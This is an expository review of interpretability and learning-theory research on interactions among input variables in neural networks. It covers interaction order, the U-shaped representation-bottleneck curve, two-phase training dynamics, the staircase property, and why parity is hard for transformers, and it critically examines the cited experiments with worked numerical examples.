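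Qin and colleagues measured sensitivity by dividing the change in each salient interaction by the average magnitude of its two values. The result is 0 for no change and 2 for a reversal of sign. The averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. An interaction that kept its sign but lost more than three-quarters of its strength would score about 1.27, so even the most stable model's interactions changed a great deal. When a model's answer changed, about half of its salient interactions reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and roughly their strength. Most salient interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

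Qin and colleagues also divided the orders into thirds. With 12 words, for instance, low orders are one to four, middle orders five to eight and high orders nine to twelve. Low-order interactions were the most stable and high-order ones the least. Errors accumulating in the dividends would produce the same pattern, and dividing by the magnitude also makes weak interactions look less stable than strong ones. The result therefore shows that the high-order values are unreliable, but not whether the instability comes from the model or the measurement.

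Sensitivity was lower in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, in larger models, and when the prompt included worked examples. It was higher in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each input, than in models that use all of them. These differences came mainly from low-order interactions, while high-order interactions stayed about as unstable. The same pattern held when Qin and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for open-ended tasks.

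### Model size and task difficulty

The number of salient interactions doesn't seem to depend much on model size. Zhang and colleagues found similar sparsity in language models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. But this result concerns the number of interactions, not their orders, and every model was limited to the same ten variables, so it can't show whether larger models combine more words when given a full page of text. Lou and colleagues found that newer models share more interactions and that the shared ones tend to be simpler, which suggests that newer models may rely more on low orders. They did not test whether order falls as models grow.

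There is better evidence that order depends on the task. Li and Zhang trained three image classifiers to distinguish birds from background, then trained the same architectures on a version of the images in which every bird was blue and every background red, so that color alone was enough to tell them apart. The share of interaction strength above order two was usually low in the networks trained on the colored images, and lower than in those trained on the original photographs. A network can therefore use fewer high-order interactions because its task has a shortcut, even if its architecture is capable of more.

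The sentence results of Ren, Gao and colleagues may also reflect how difficult the sentences were. On sentences where the average score did not rise steadily as more words were kept, the three language models averaged 43, 80 and 66 salient interactions, compared with 29, 51 and 30 on the other sentences. Ren, Gao and colleagues suggest that language is so diverse that the models were not fully trained on such sentences. Harder sentences might involve more interactions, but these figures don't include the interactions' orders.

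Among other kinds of classifier, greater accuracy doesn't always require higher orders. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) compared an additive model, boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels each case by its most similar training examples. Competitive accuracy seemed to require some interaction, but some classifiers had more than it required. The nearest-neighbor classifier had a high average order even though its rule is easy to state, so high order alone doesn't make a function hard to explain.

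### Dropping everything above order four

The most useful test for human understanding would be to remove all interactions above order four and measure how well the rest reproduce the network's scores. The fits by Kang and colleagues with sets of up to four inputs come closest to this test. They missed almost none of the variation in the scores for short reviews and 16% for short question-answering texts. The loss is unmeasured for the ten-variable image and language studies. The R² of 0.997 found by Zhang and colleagues is for the 100 strongest interactions of any order, so it doesn't show how much would be lost by removing those above order four.

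Even with a full list of dividends, the answer depends on whether one deletes the high orders or fits the low orders again without them. Consider a constructed example with ten words, in which the score depends only on the number m of words left in place:

v = (m/10)^1.5

The score rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its steepness corresponds to a p of 1.5, within the range that Ren, Gao and colleagues measured. Its exact dividends are:

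| Order | Number of sets | Dividend of each set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +0.032 | +0.32 |
| 2 | 45 | +0.026 | +1.18 |
| 3 | 120 | −0.009 | −1.10 |
| 4 | 210 | +0.006 | +1.23 |
| 5 | 252 | −0.005 | −1.13 |
| 6 | 210 | +0.004 | +0.79 |
| 7 | 120 | −0.003 | −0.39 |
| 8–10 | 56 | +0.003 or −0.003 | +0.11 |

Deleting all terms above order four raises the predicted full score from the correct value of 1 to 1.63. But a new fit using only single words and pairs, with 0.046 for each word and 0.012 for each pair, predicts every masked score to within 0.015. Even the best fit with single words alone has an R² of 0.987. A function can therefore have large totals at orders five and six even when low-order terms describe it almost perfectly.

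The number of salient interactions is just as uncertain. At a threshold of 2% of the full score, only the 55 single words and pairs in the table are salient. At a threshold of 5% of the strongest dividend, all 1,023 sets are. The search that Zhang and colleagues used tolerates small errors, so for this function it could return the list of words and pairs instead of the exact dividends. That would be a sensible simplification, but it means their order distributions are not directly comparable with those of exact dividends.

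A refit can also look better than it is because R² over all masks gives little weight to a high-order OR, just as it does to a high-order AND. An OR of ten words has the same effect on every input except the fully masked one, so a constant can replace it almost everywhere. A test of the four-variable limit would therefore need to report the error on the intact and fully masked inputs as well as R² over all masks.

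## Measuring a pair of inputs in larger and larger contexts

Researchers can compute every interaction among ten variables, but not among the 256 patches of a divided photograph. Huiqi Deng, Qihan Ren and colleagues therefore measured only pairs of patches and varied how many other patches were visible. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), they concluded that networks easily learn very simple and very complex interactions but have difficulty learning those in between. "Complex" here means that a pair interacts while most of the image is visible. If it also meant high interaction order, the finding would imply that networks routinely combine far more variables than a person can follow.

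### The curve and where it appears

For a pair of inputs i and j, choose m of the other inputs as the context S, mask the rest, and compute the same four-part difference as in the film review. The average over all contexts of size m is

I(m) = average of v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

Averaging I(m) over all context sizes gives the Shapley interaction index. To describe a whole network, Deng and colleagues average the absolute value of I(m) over pairs and images, then divide the result by its mean over all context sizes. A strength of 1 is therefore average for that network.

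They couldn't try every context, so they sampled some. For image classifiers, they used 50 correctly classified images, 200 pairs of nearby patches per image, 13 context sizes, and 100 random contexts for each pair and size. They used the log odds of the correct class as the score and filled masked patches with the average pixel value.

The curves were usually U-shaped, with high strength when the context held less than 10% or more than 90% of the inputs and low strength near 50%. The first experiments covered convolutional image networks, which build up features from small neighborhoods of pixels, and small networks trained on two tables with 12 and 10 features. In December 2025, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* added five vision transformers, five networks for three-dimensional point clouds, and four language models: BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet and ALBERT. The U shape appeared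 throughout. All four language models are small by current standards and classified short texts, so the result doesn't cover chatbots that write long answers.

### How each order contributes

The four-part difference in a context S is the sum of all dividends on sets that contain i, j and any selection of inputs from S. A dividend on the pair plus t other inputs therefore counts only when all t are in the context. Among contexts of size m, the share that includes them is

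C(n−2−t, m−t) / C(n−2, m)

This share is the weight of the dividend in I(m). With ten inputs, the weights are:

| Order of the interaction | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 6 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the pair alone) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A pure pair interaction contributes equally at every context size m, while a three-way interaction contributes in proportion to m/8. At m = 0 the measure is the pair's own dividend. At m = 8 it is the sum of every dividend that includes the pair, from order two to order ten. A large value in large contexts therefore doesn't show that high-order interactions are present.

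Low orders can even produce the whole U. Suppose every pair of ten patches has a dividend of 1, every triple has a dividend of −1/4, and there are no other interactions. Each pair belongs to eight triples, so

I(m) = 1 − 8 × (1/4) × (m/8) = 1 − m/4

The pair's interaction is 1 with no context, 0 with four other patches, and −1 with all eight. Its absolute value falls to zero and rises again, although no interaction has an order above three. In this example, the patches reinforce one another when few are visible and become redundant when most are.

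The curve also doesn't show how much each context size contributes to the output. Deng and colleagues prove that the full score equals the fully masked score, plus the effects of single inputs, plus every I(m) multiplied by

(n − m − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

With ten inputs, this weight is 9/90 at m = 0 and 1/90 at m = 8. With 256 patches, the largest context has 1/255 of the weight of the smallest, so the large-context end of the U contributes far less to the score than the small-context end, even when both are equally high.

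### The theorem about learning

Deng and colleagues attribute the U shape to how networks are trained. At each training step, the weights change in proportion to a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. Because the score is a weighted sum of the I(m), the gradient splits into parts, one for each pair and context size. They call the typical size of a part the learning strength.

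Each I(m) is an average over C(n−2, m) contexts. Suppose that the gradient of the four-part difference has a mean of zero, has the same variance at every context size, and is independent from one context to another. Its average then shrinks with the square root of the number of contexts, as the average of many coin flips does. Multiplying by the weight in the output gives a learning strength proportional to

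(n − m − 1) / √C(n−2, m)

For ten inputs, the formula gives 9 at m = 0, about 0.6 at m = 4 and 1 at m = 8. Its value is lowest in the middle because there are 70 contexts of size four but only one of size zero and one of size eight.

To check the zero-mean assumption, Deng and colleagues computed gradients for the first layer of a ResNet-18, using ten images, ten pairs per image and 1,000 contexts per image. The means were small in all five of the directions in which the gradients varied most. After 40 rounds of training, the largest mean was 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.98.

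With 256 patches, the formula requires the mean to be almost exactly zero. About 10⁷⁵ contexts contain half of the remaining patches, so the formula puts the learning strength at that size about 10³⁸ times lower than at m = 0. Even a mean of one-billionth would dominate the average and prevent cancellation on that scale.

The independence assumption is harder to defend. If two patches have a pure pair interaction, the four-part difference is the same in every context, so it doesn't average out. Even without such an interaction, two masked images that share most of their patches are likely to produce similar gradients. Assuming independence excludes the consistent interactions that a network would most plausibly learn.

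Deng and colleagues replace n in the formula with a smaller number, n′, to match the measured curves. Their reason is that a network's internal features are highly redundant. The resulting match is close for several networks, but they choose n′ to fit the curve rather than measuring it separately, and they rescale both curves to equal 1 at m = 0. The match therefore shows that a formula of this shape can describe the data, but not that it can predict them.

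*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that with 100 or more inputs, the original formula leaves almost no learning strength beyond the smallest contexts. Yet networks perform well on tasks such as fitting two proteins together, which depend on many atoms at once. The paper also reports that the gradients don't follow a normal distribution, but this doesn't affect the theorem, because the variance of an average of independent values follows the same rule whatever their distribution.

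### Random scores also produce a U

The averaging that makes the learning strength dip also affects the measured interactions themselves. Replace the network with a table of independent random scores, each with variance σ². A four-part difference then has variance 4σ². Different contexts of the same size use different scores, so their differences are independent, and the typical size of I(m) is

2σ / √C(n−2, m)

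| Context size m | Number of contexts | Theorem's learning strength | Typical I(m) for random scores, in σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 28 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 28 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

For the random table, the difference in any single context is typically 2σ, whatever the context size. The curve dips only because positive and negative values cancel when there are many contexts to average.

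Sampling changes this result for images. Except at the two extremes, where only one context exists, each size has far more than 100 contexts. The average of 100 random ones is typically 0.2σ, whether the context holds 5%, 50% or 95% of the patches, so random scores would give a flat curve with a spike at each end. But the table with ten features has at most 70 contexts of any one size, so 100 draws cover most of them and the dip remains.

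Independent noise thus can't explain an image curve that falls gradually as the context grows from 10% to 50% of the patches. Cancellation could still explain it, because real masked images are not independent. Two random contexts that each keep half the patches differ on about half of all patches, while two that each keep 95%, or 5%, differ on less than 10%. The interaction of a pair therefore probably varies most between middle-sized contexts, and values that vary more cancel more when averaged.

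The gradient measurements by Deng and colleagues fit this explanation. Along the main direction in the trained ResNet-18, the standard deviation for single contexts was 0.40 with 5% of the patches visible, 0.87 with 50% and 1.55 with 95%, so the gradients were not weakest at 50% before averaging. These measurements don't settle the question because they are of gradients rather than interactions. A simple test that would settle it is to take the absolute value of the interaction in each context before averaging. If the dip disappeared, pairs would be interacting about as strongly in half-visible images as at other levels of visibility, but less consistently.

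Deng and colleagues also found that repeated estimates differed by less than 5% when they drew more than 100 contexts and by less than 10% when they drew more than 200 pairs. Normalizing each image separately barely changed the curves. These checks rule out unlucky samples and a few dominant images as explanations for the curves, but they would not detect cancellation.

### Untrained networks and other architectures

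Testing an untrained network helps show whether a pattern comes from learning. Wu and colleagues ran the original code on ResNet-50 and on MLP-Mixer, an image network that mixes information across all patches from the first layer. With random weights, both networks already had much stronger interactions when the context contained less than 20% or more than 80% of the patches than when it contained an amount in between. The curves changed little over 200 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, although MLP-Mixer's became smoother.

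The U is present before the first weight update, so it can't be a product of learning. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* nevertheless describes it as an intrinsic property of learning, partly because it appears by the tenth round of training and then stays stable. The untrained curve depends on the architecture, the masking and the averaging as well as the images, so Wu and colleagues' name for it, the "data distribution" of interactions, is too specific.

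The U is avoidable. Wu and colleagues also studied graph networks, which treat the atoms of a molecule as connected points. The molecules had 10 to 18 atoms, and they deleted atoms instead of replacing them with a baseline. On one set of molecules, the network EGNN had its strongest interactions in small contexts before training and in contexts containing 50% to 80% of the atoms afterwards. Wu and colleagues suggest that medium-sized groups of atoms often determine a molecule's chemical properties.

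Training can also change the curve for images. In *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fill in hidden patches before training them to classify images. Compared with networks trained without the first step, a vision transformer had stronger interactions in contexts of 5% to 50% of the patches, and a ResNet-50 in contexts of 10% to 55%. One likely reason is that the networks had already seen partly hidden images in training. The middle of the curve depends on how a network handles such images, so a dip there may partly reflect missingness bias.

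Interaction strength at different context sizes also depends on the architecture. In *MogaNet*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) combined filters covering small, medium and large areas in one convolutional network, and found that its interactions in middle-sized contexts were stronger than those of several existing designs. A small version, MogaNet-T, reached 80.0% accuracy on ImageNet with 5.2 million parameters. They suggest that the middle-context interactions explain this efficiency, but the new design changed many things at once.

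### Training networks toward small or large contexts

Deng and colleagues tested the role of context size more directly, by adding a term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. They mask an image twice, so that a fraction r₁ of the patches is visible in one version and a larger fraction r₂, including all the first ones, in the other. They then compute

Δu = v(larger set) − (r₂/r₁) × v(smaller set)

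If patches contributed independently and the fully masked score were zero, the two terms would cancel on average. The remainder comes from interactions in contexts of up to r₂n patches, with the greatest weight near r₁n. One version of the extra loss strengthens those interactions by training the network to classify images from Δu alone, while the other weakens them by training it to make Δu useless for classification.

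Training made Δu uninformative for r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 1 in a small-context network, rewarded classification from Δu for r₁ = 0.3 and r₂ = 0.7 in a middle-context network, and made the scores of half-masked images uninformative in a large-context network. The measured curves shifted as intended.

The table combines results from the 2021 and 2025 papers. The first three columns of figures are for AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images. The last column is for an eight-layer network that predicts income from census data, after an attack that searches for small input changes that cause errors.

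| Training | Test accuracy | Training loss | Gap between training and test loss | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward small contexts | 87.0% | 0.093 | 0.384 | 44.7% |
| Normal | 88.5% | 0.004 | 0.580 | 39.3% |
| Toward middle contexts | 86.7% | – | – | 18.1% |
| Toward large contexts | 88.7% | 0.004 | 0.761 | 2.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary images changed little, so networks don't need a U-shaped curve to classify well. Strengthening interactions in medium-sized contexts didn't improve accuracy either. On Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet reached 53.9% with the middle-context loss and 56.0% with normal training, while the small-context version did best at 58.7%.

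*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* concludes that small-context networks generalize better and large-context networks fit the training data better. The loss gaps support the claim about generalization. The claim about fit holds for the networks trained on tabular data but not for the image networks, where large-context training never gave a lower training loss than normal training. On Tiny-ImageNet the training loss was higher, at 0.027 for AlexNet compared with 0.016 under normal training.

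The differences under attack are large on the census data but much smaller on the television news data, where the eight-layer network's accuracy ranged from 20.6% for large contexts to 28.9% for small ones. The comparison also confounds context size with training method, because the middle-context networks had only a rewarding loss, while the other two kinds also had a penalizing one.

A pure pair interaction contributes at every context size, so a penalty on large contexts reduces it along with interactions of order ten. These results therefore do not show that high-order interactions make networks fragile. The small-context loss pushes a network toward adding up evidence patch by patch, and that alone may improve generalization.

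A similar problem affects a test of whether large-context networks rely more on an object's overall structure. Deng and colleagues compared accuracy after hiding random patches with accuracy after hiding only the border, and found the largest difference in large-context networks. But the extra loss had trained these networks to give uninformative answers when a random half of the patches was hidden, so they would do badly on randomly masked images whether or not they had learned more about structure.

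### The comparison with human vision

Deng and colleagues also claim that the U reveals a gap between networks and people. They say people learn little from a few scattered patches of a horse, or from extra patches once most of the horse is visible, and learn most in between, where the network's interactions are weakest. Their evidence is a drawing of this contrast and an appeal to common experience. The conference slides for *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* repeat the contrast with pictures but include no measurements of people. The main text of the 2025 paper omits the comparison.

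The description of human vision is plausible, but it concerns a different quantity. How much a viewer learns from one more patch is a change in the score. A pair interaction measures how much that change itself depends on another patch. The two can peak in different places, as the earlier example with ten patches shows. If pairs have dividends of 1 and triples −1/4, the score depends only on the number of visible patches:

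| Visible patches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.75 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 12.25 | 14 | 15 | 15 |

The first and last patches add nothing, and the fifth and sixth add the most, 2.5 each, as Deng and colleagues describe for a human viewer. Yet the interaction between the pair is strongest when either none or all of the other patches are visible, and it is zero when four are visible. Deng and colleagues attribute this U-shaped pattern to networks, but a person who sees exactly as they suppose could show it too.

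To find out, researchers would have to show people the same masked images, in all four versions for each pair and context, and put their answers on the same scale as the network's scores.

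## Why networks tend to learn low orders first

The U-shaped curves that Wu and colleagues measured for image networks changed little during training, but the orders of AND and OR interactions change a great deal. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) computed these interactions at successive points in training and found that networks learned simple ones first and more complex ones later.

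### Two phases of training

The networks classified handwritten digits, photographs, sentences from film reviews and three-dimensional shapes. They included the image classifiers LeNet, AlexNet and VGG, two small BERT language models, and DGCNN, a network for shapes made of points. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained the networks for 512 epochs (passes through the training data) and used ten variables per input, which were random patches from the central part of an image, tokens of a sentence, or clusters of points.

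All the networks went through the same sequence. Before training, medium-order interactions were the strongest. In the first phase, medium and high orders weakened and low orders grew, until the networks used almost only low orders. In the second phase, they added interactions of gradually increasing order, and the gap between training and test loss widened, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

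The timings match partly by definition, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues set the boundary between the phases at the epoch when the gap began to grow. The empirical finding is that the networks had mostly low-order interactions at that epoch. Test accuracy kept rising in the second phase, so the networks were still learning useful patterns along with overfitted ones.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues found the same two phases in a similar set of networks. They counted an interaction as salient if its effect was at least 3% of the average difference between the full and fully masked scores. They divided the strength at each order by the average over all orders to make epochs comparable.

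These two steps can make an order seem to fade when it hasn't changed. Suppose noise gives sixth-order dividends a typical size of 0.08 throughout training. When the average score difference is 1, the threshold is 0.03, and about 70% of these dividends exceed it. Once training raises the difference to 10, the threshold is 0.3, and almost none do. The first phase could therefore be partly due to low orders growing rather than high orders disappearing.

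*A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives nearly the opposite account of late training. It describes a quick curve-fitting phase, then a slower phase in which the network discards irrelevant information about its inputs, and argues that the slower phase is essential for generalization. The two accounts may describe different periods, because the curve-fitting phase lasts until the training loss reaches zero and could include both phases of the interaction studies. If so, order might fall again with much longer training.

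### Noise at the start

Noise alone would produce the medium-order peak seen before training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues assume that interactions in an untrained network are random, with the same variance at every order. The total strength at order k is then proportional to the number of sets of that size. With ten variables, this strength peaks at order five, and orders four to six make up 66% of the total across all orders. The earlier calculation put the noise in the scores instead, as the 2024 proof by Ren, Zhang and colleagues does, and gave a peak at order six.

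The starting pattern mostly reflects how many medium-sized sets there are. Both assumptions give a peak in the middle, so the pattern is not evidence that networks have a built-in preference for medium orders.

### How the 2024 proof works

Ren, Zhang and colleagues explain the second phase by treating training as a regression with shrinking noise. They use the finished network's interactions as targets. Each interaction has a trigger, which equals 1 when all its variables are present and 0 otherwise. To represent an earlier stage of training, they add noise with variance 2^k σ² to the trigger of each interaction of order k, then find the weights that minimize the average squared error. They assume σ² falls toward zero during training, which brings the weights closer to the targets.

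The simplest case has one interaction, with a true effect of d. All k of its variables are present in a fraction 2^−k of the masks, so a weight of w gives an average squared error of

2^−k (d − w)² + 2^k σ² w²

The first term is the error from using the wrong weight, and the second is the error from the noise. The best weight is

w = d / (1 + 4^k σ²)

| Order k | Share of the effect learned, σ² = 0.01 | Share learned, σ² = 0.0001 |
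|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 100% |
| 4 | 28% | 98% |
| 6 | 2% | 71% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1% |

High-order interactions are at a disadvantage because their triggers are noisier and fewer masks activate them. As the noise falls, the network learns progressively higher orders. The full calculation includes all interactions at once. Ren, Zhang and colleagues checked numerically that each order's advantage over the next shrinks as σ² falls.

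The calculated distributions matched the measured ones well, but Ren, Zhang and colleagues chose σ² at each epoch to give the best match and took the targets from the finished network. They prove that low orders come first if training behaves like a steady reduction in noise, but they don't derive this behavior from the training procedure. They describe the first phase as the high-noise solution replacing the random starting interactions, without deriving this separately.

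Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found the same sequence in text without masking inputs to compute dividends. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, they trained a BERT-like model with four attention layers to fill in missing words in WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles. They then tested it on copies of the text that preserved only interactions up to a chosen order. For roughly the first 20 epochs, the model's loss was similar on all the copies. After about 60 epochs, it had stopped improving on the low-order copies but was still improving on those with higher orders. GPT models trained to predict the next token also learned low orders first.

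Rende and colleagues also show how training itself can produce this sequence. They analyze a simplified model with two attention layers whose weights all start at zero. The second layer can use single words directly, but products of two words require both layers. The gradient for each first-layer weight is multiplied by second-layer weights, so the first layer can't change until the second layer's weights have moved away from zero. In an experiment with three layers, the layers changed in order from last to first, and the loss fell in steps as the model learned each higher order.

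### Which orders carry over to new data

Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared the average interactions in training and test images, using four image classifiers, and found that they became steadily less similar as the order rose. They also trained networks on data in which 0.17% of the labels were wrong, and the networks used much higher orders to classify the mislabeled images than the correctly labeled ones. This makes sense if the networks memorized the exceptions. To label one picture of a cat as a truck without changing how it labels other cats, a network has to respond to a combination of details that the other pictures lack.

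Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly in 2026. They split the training set of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, into two halves and trained a VGG-16 network on each. They treated the second half as test data. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalizable if it was also salient in the second network, with the same sign.

After 256 epochs of training, more than 70% of the networks' first-order effect was generalizable, compared with 32.75% of the sixth-order effect. Across all orders, 42.7% of the positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect was generalizable. After only eight epochs, most of the interaction strength had been at orders one and two.

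Chance explains part of the difference between orders, as it does for the interactions that language models share, because there are far fewer possible single-patch effects than sixth-order ones. But if the second network had 20 salient sixth-order effects out of 420 possible ones, random matches would cover only about 2% of the first network's. Most of the sixth-order effect did not carry over, but the part that did is far too large to be a coincidence.

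Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, propose that a network's interactions are a mixture of two distributions. In their account, generalizable interactions weaken as order rises, while non-generalizable interactions are strongest at medium orders, forming a spindle-shaped distribution. They found the decaying distribution at the end of the first phase. When they subtracted it from the distribution measured after overfitting, the result was a spindle.

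They also added random noise to the weights of trained image networks and, separately, small adversarial changes to the images. In both cases, the interactions changed in a spindle pattern that grew with the disturbance. Random changes in dividends form a spindle anyway, though, and the experiments don't show whether a given medium-order interaction is noise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't determine whether an individual interaction generalizes.

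There is good evidence that small image classifiers learn low orders earlier and that these orders generalize better, but the evidence for language models is more limited. Zhang, Lin and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both used small BERT models that classify sentences, and Rende and colleagues also used small models. Zhang and colleagues compared large language models only after training. The two phases might also be hard to identify during a large model's pretraining. Developers often train such a model on most of its text only once or a few times, so the gap between training and test loss may stay small.

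### Climbing from low orders to high ones

Networks can learn some high-order interactions easily if lower-order ones lead up to them. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared two functions of 30 inputs, each +1 or −1. The first was the product of ten of the inputs:

x₁x₂x₃ … x₁₀

With inputs of +1 and −1, this product is a parity function. The second was a staircase function, which adds the products of every lower order:

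x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂x₃ … x₁₀

A five-layer network trained on each function with the same settings learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the bare product, although the product is one of the staircase's ten terms. It learned the staircase's terms in order of size, smallest first.

Counting the possibilities helps explain the difference. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten inputs out of 30. For the bare product, a partly correct choice gives training no advantage to build on, as with the decision trees in ProxySPEX. In the staircase, x₁ has an effect of its own, so a learner can find it among 30 candidates, then look for the input that combines with x₁ among the other 29, and so on. Ten such steps involve only 255 candidates in total.

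Abbe and colleagues say that a function has the staircase property if every set of two or more inputs with a non-zero Fourier coefficient contains a set with one input fewer whose coefficient is also non-zero. They prove that a network can learn any such function in time polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of terms and M, where every non-zero coefficient has a magnitude between 1/M and M. The proof is for a special network with squared activations, trained one neuron at a time, but the experiment used a standard network and ordinary training.

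An AND of ten inputs also has the staircase property, because every subset of its inputs has a nonzero Fourier coefficient. But each non-constant coefficient is about 0.001 in size, so M is about 1,000 and the guarantee is weak.

*The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a nearly exact condition for two-layer networks to learn a function when the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of inputs. It must be possible to arrange the function's terms so that each adds at most one input that no earlier term contains. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets this condition, but x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not, because its second term adds two new inputs. The paper suggests that in deeper networks, the largest number of new inputs added by any one term may matter more than the total number of inputs involved.

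This kind of learning would produce the nesting that Butler and colleagues found in language models, but the nesting doesn't prove that the models learned this way, because an AND has nested Fourier coefficients however a network learned it. The theory also describes interactions across a whole dataset, whereas Butler and colleagues measured the effects of masking a single input.

### Why parity is hard for transformers

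Transformers, the attention-based networks behind modern language models, particularly struggle with functions that depend on every input. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces this to average sensitivity, the number of inputs that would each change the output if flipped, averaged over all possible settings of the inputs. With 25 inputs, the average sensitivity is 25 for parity, about 4 for a majority vote, and 1 for a function that reports the first input. For a function with two equally common outputs, average sensitivity equals the mean dimension of the Fourier coefficients.

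An attention head takes a weighted average over all positions. If the weights are spread over n positions, changing one input shifts the average by only about 1/n. Changing one bit reverses the parity, so the network has to amplify this small shift, either with large weights or through layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard size. This also amplifies the effect of any small error in the network's weights.

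Hahn and Rofin prove that this makes a highly sensitive transformer fragile. If a transformer with enough units per layer computes parity on long enough inputs, even a tiny random change to its weights produces an average squared error close to 1. When the correct answers are +1 and −1, a network that always outputs zero does equally well. The weights that compute parity are therefore isolated in a very small region, and training is unlikely to find them.

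Hahn and Rofin's experiments agree with the theory. They trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. As the inputs got longer, the solutions for parity became more fragile, while the fragility of those for majority voting and reporting the first bit hardly changed. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, fragility rose suddenly just as the loss fell to zero. They also trained transformers on part of the data from random functions of ten bits. On the remaining inputs, the transformers' answers were less sensitive than the true functions, so the transformers had generalized using simpler rules.

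*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a related explanation, arguing that higher orders require more strongly curved functions, which makes the network's loss more sharply curved too. For example, a transformer can compute parity by counting the −1s and then using a block of neurons to determine whether the count is even. The block computes a function that alternates between two values each time the count rises by one.

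Hahn and Rofin's theory also explains why randomly initialized transformers have low average sensitivity. This is compatible with the medium-order interactions in untrained networks because the two results use different measures. Average sensitivity weights Fourier terms by their variance, while the spindle adds up the absolute sizes of dividends, which can be large at medium orders even for a smooth function. The low sensitivity suggests that untrained transformers are not just tables of random scores, which would have a mean dimension of about five for ten inputs.

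Hahn and Rofin point out that their theorems apply to very long inputs and to transformers that process the whole input at once. Most large language models instead process input from left to right. The theorems also describe which solutions are possible, not how training proceeds.

### Pairs and triples in attention

An attention head compares positions two at a time. For each position, it computes a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. To score a pair, it multiplies each number in one position's query by the matching number in the other's key, then adds the products. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

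*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) compares two tasks on a list of N whole numbers. In the pair task, the network must report for each number x whether the list contains a number y such that x + y is a multiple of M. In the triple task, it must report for each x whether the list contains two numbers y and z such that x + y + z is a multiple of M.

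A single attention head can solve the pair task with queries and keys of only three numbers each. It treats each number as an angle, a = 2πx/M and b = 2πy/M. The cosine of the combined angle is a sum of products:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The result is 1 when x + y is a multiple of M and smaller otherwise, so with enough scaling nearly all the attention goes to matching numbers. The third number lets the head attend to a blank position if there is no match.

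Sanford and colleagues prove that, to solve the triple task, a single attention layer must grow almost in proportion to the length of the list. They measure the layer's size as the number of heads times the length of each key times the number of bits per value. In the proof, two people each hold part of the list. If a small layer could detect triples, they could use it to check whether two sets overlap while exchanging fewer bits than that problem requires.

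The theorem probably doesn't exclude triple detection at GPT-3's input length of 2,048 tokens. GPT-3 has keys of 128 numbers, so one head with 16-bit values already has a size of 2,048, and each layer has 96 heads. The theorem also applies only to one layer, and two layers can solve the restricted cases that Sanford and colleagues use in the proof. They conjecture, though, that the general task is hard for any number of layers.

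Many practical triples are easier to find. If y and z are always neighbors, one layer can add each pair of neighbors and the next can look for a match. If all three numbers are close together, one layer can collect the surrounding numbers and a block of neurons can check them. Sanford and colleagues suggest that language models use such clues to connect a subject, verb and object, for example by finding two of them first and then adding the third.

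A single attention head compares positions in pairs, but it can produce interactions of high measured order between the input and the output. Softmax divides each weight by a total over all positions, so the weight on one word depends on every other word that the head can attend to.

Some researchers have built attention that scores triples directly. In 2-simplicial attention, each position has a query q and two keys, k and k′, and the score for positions i, j and l is

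Σ q_i k_j k′_l, summed over the numbers in each list

An input of n tokens has n³ triple scores, compared with n² pair scores in ordinary attention. *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (2026) points out that one can multiply the query by one key and then compare the result with the other key as usual. A triple score is therefore an ordinary pair score with a combined query, but there are n² combined queries instead of n ordinary ones.

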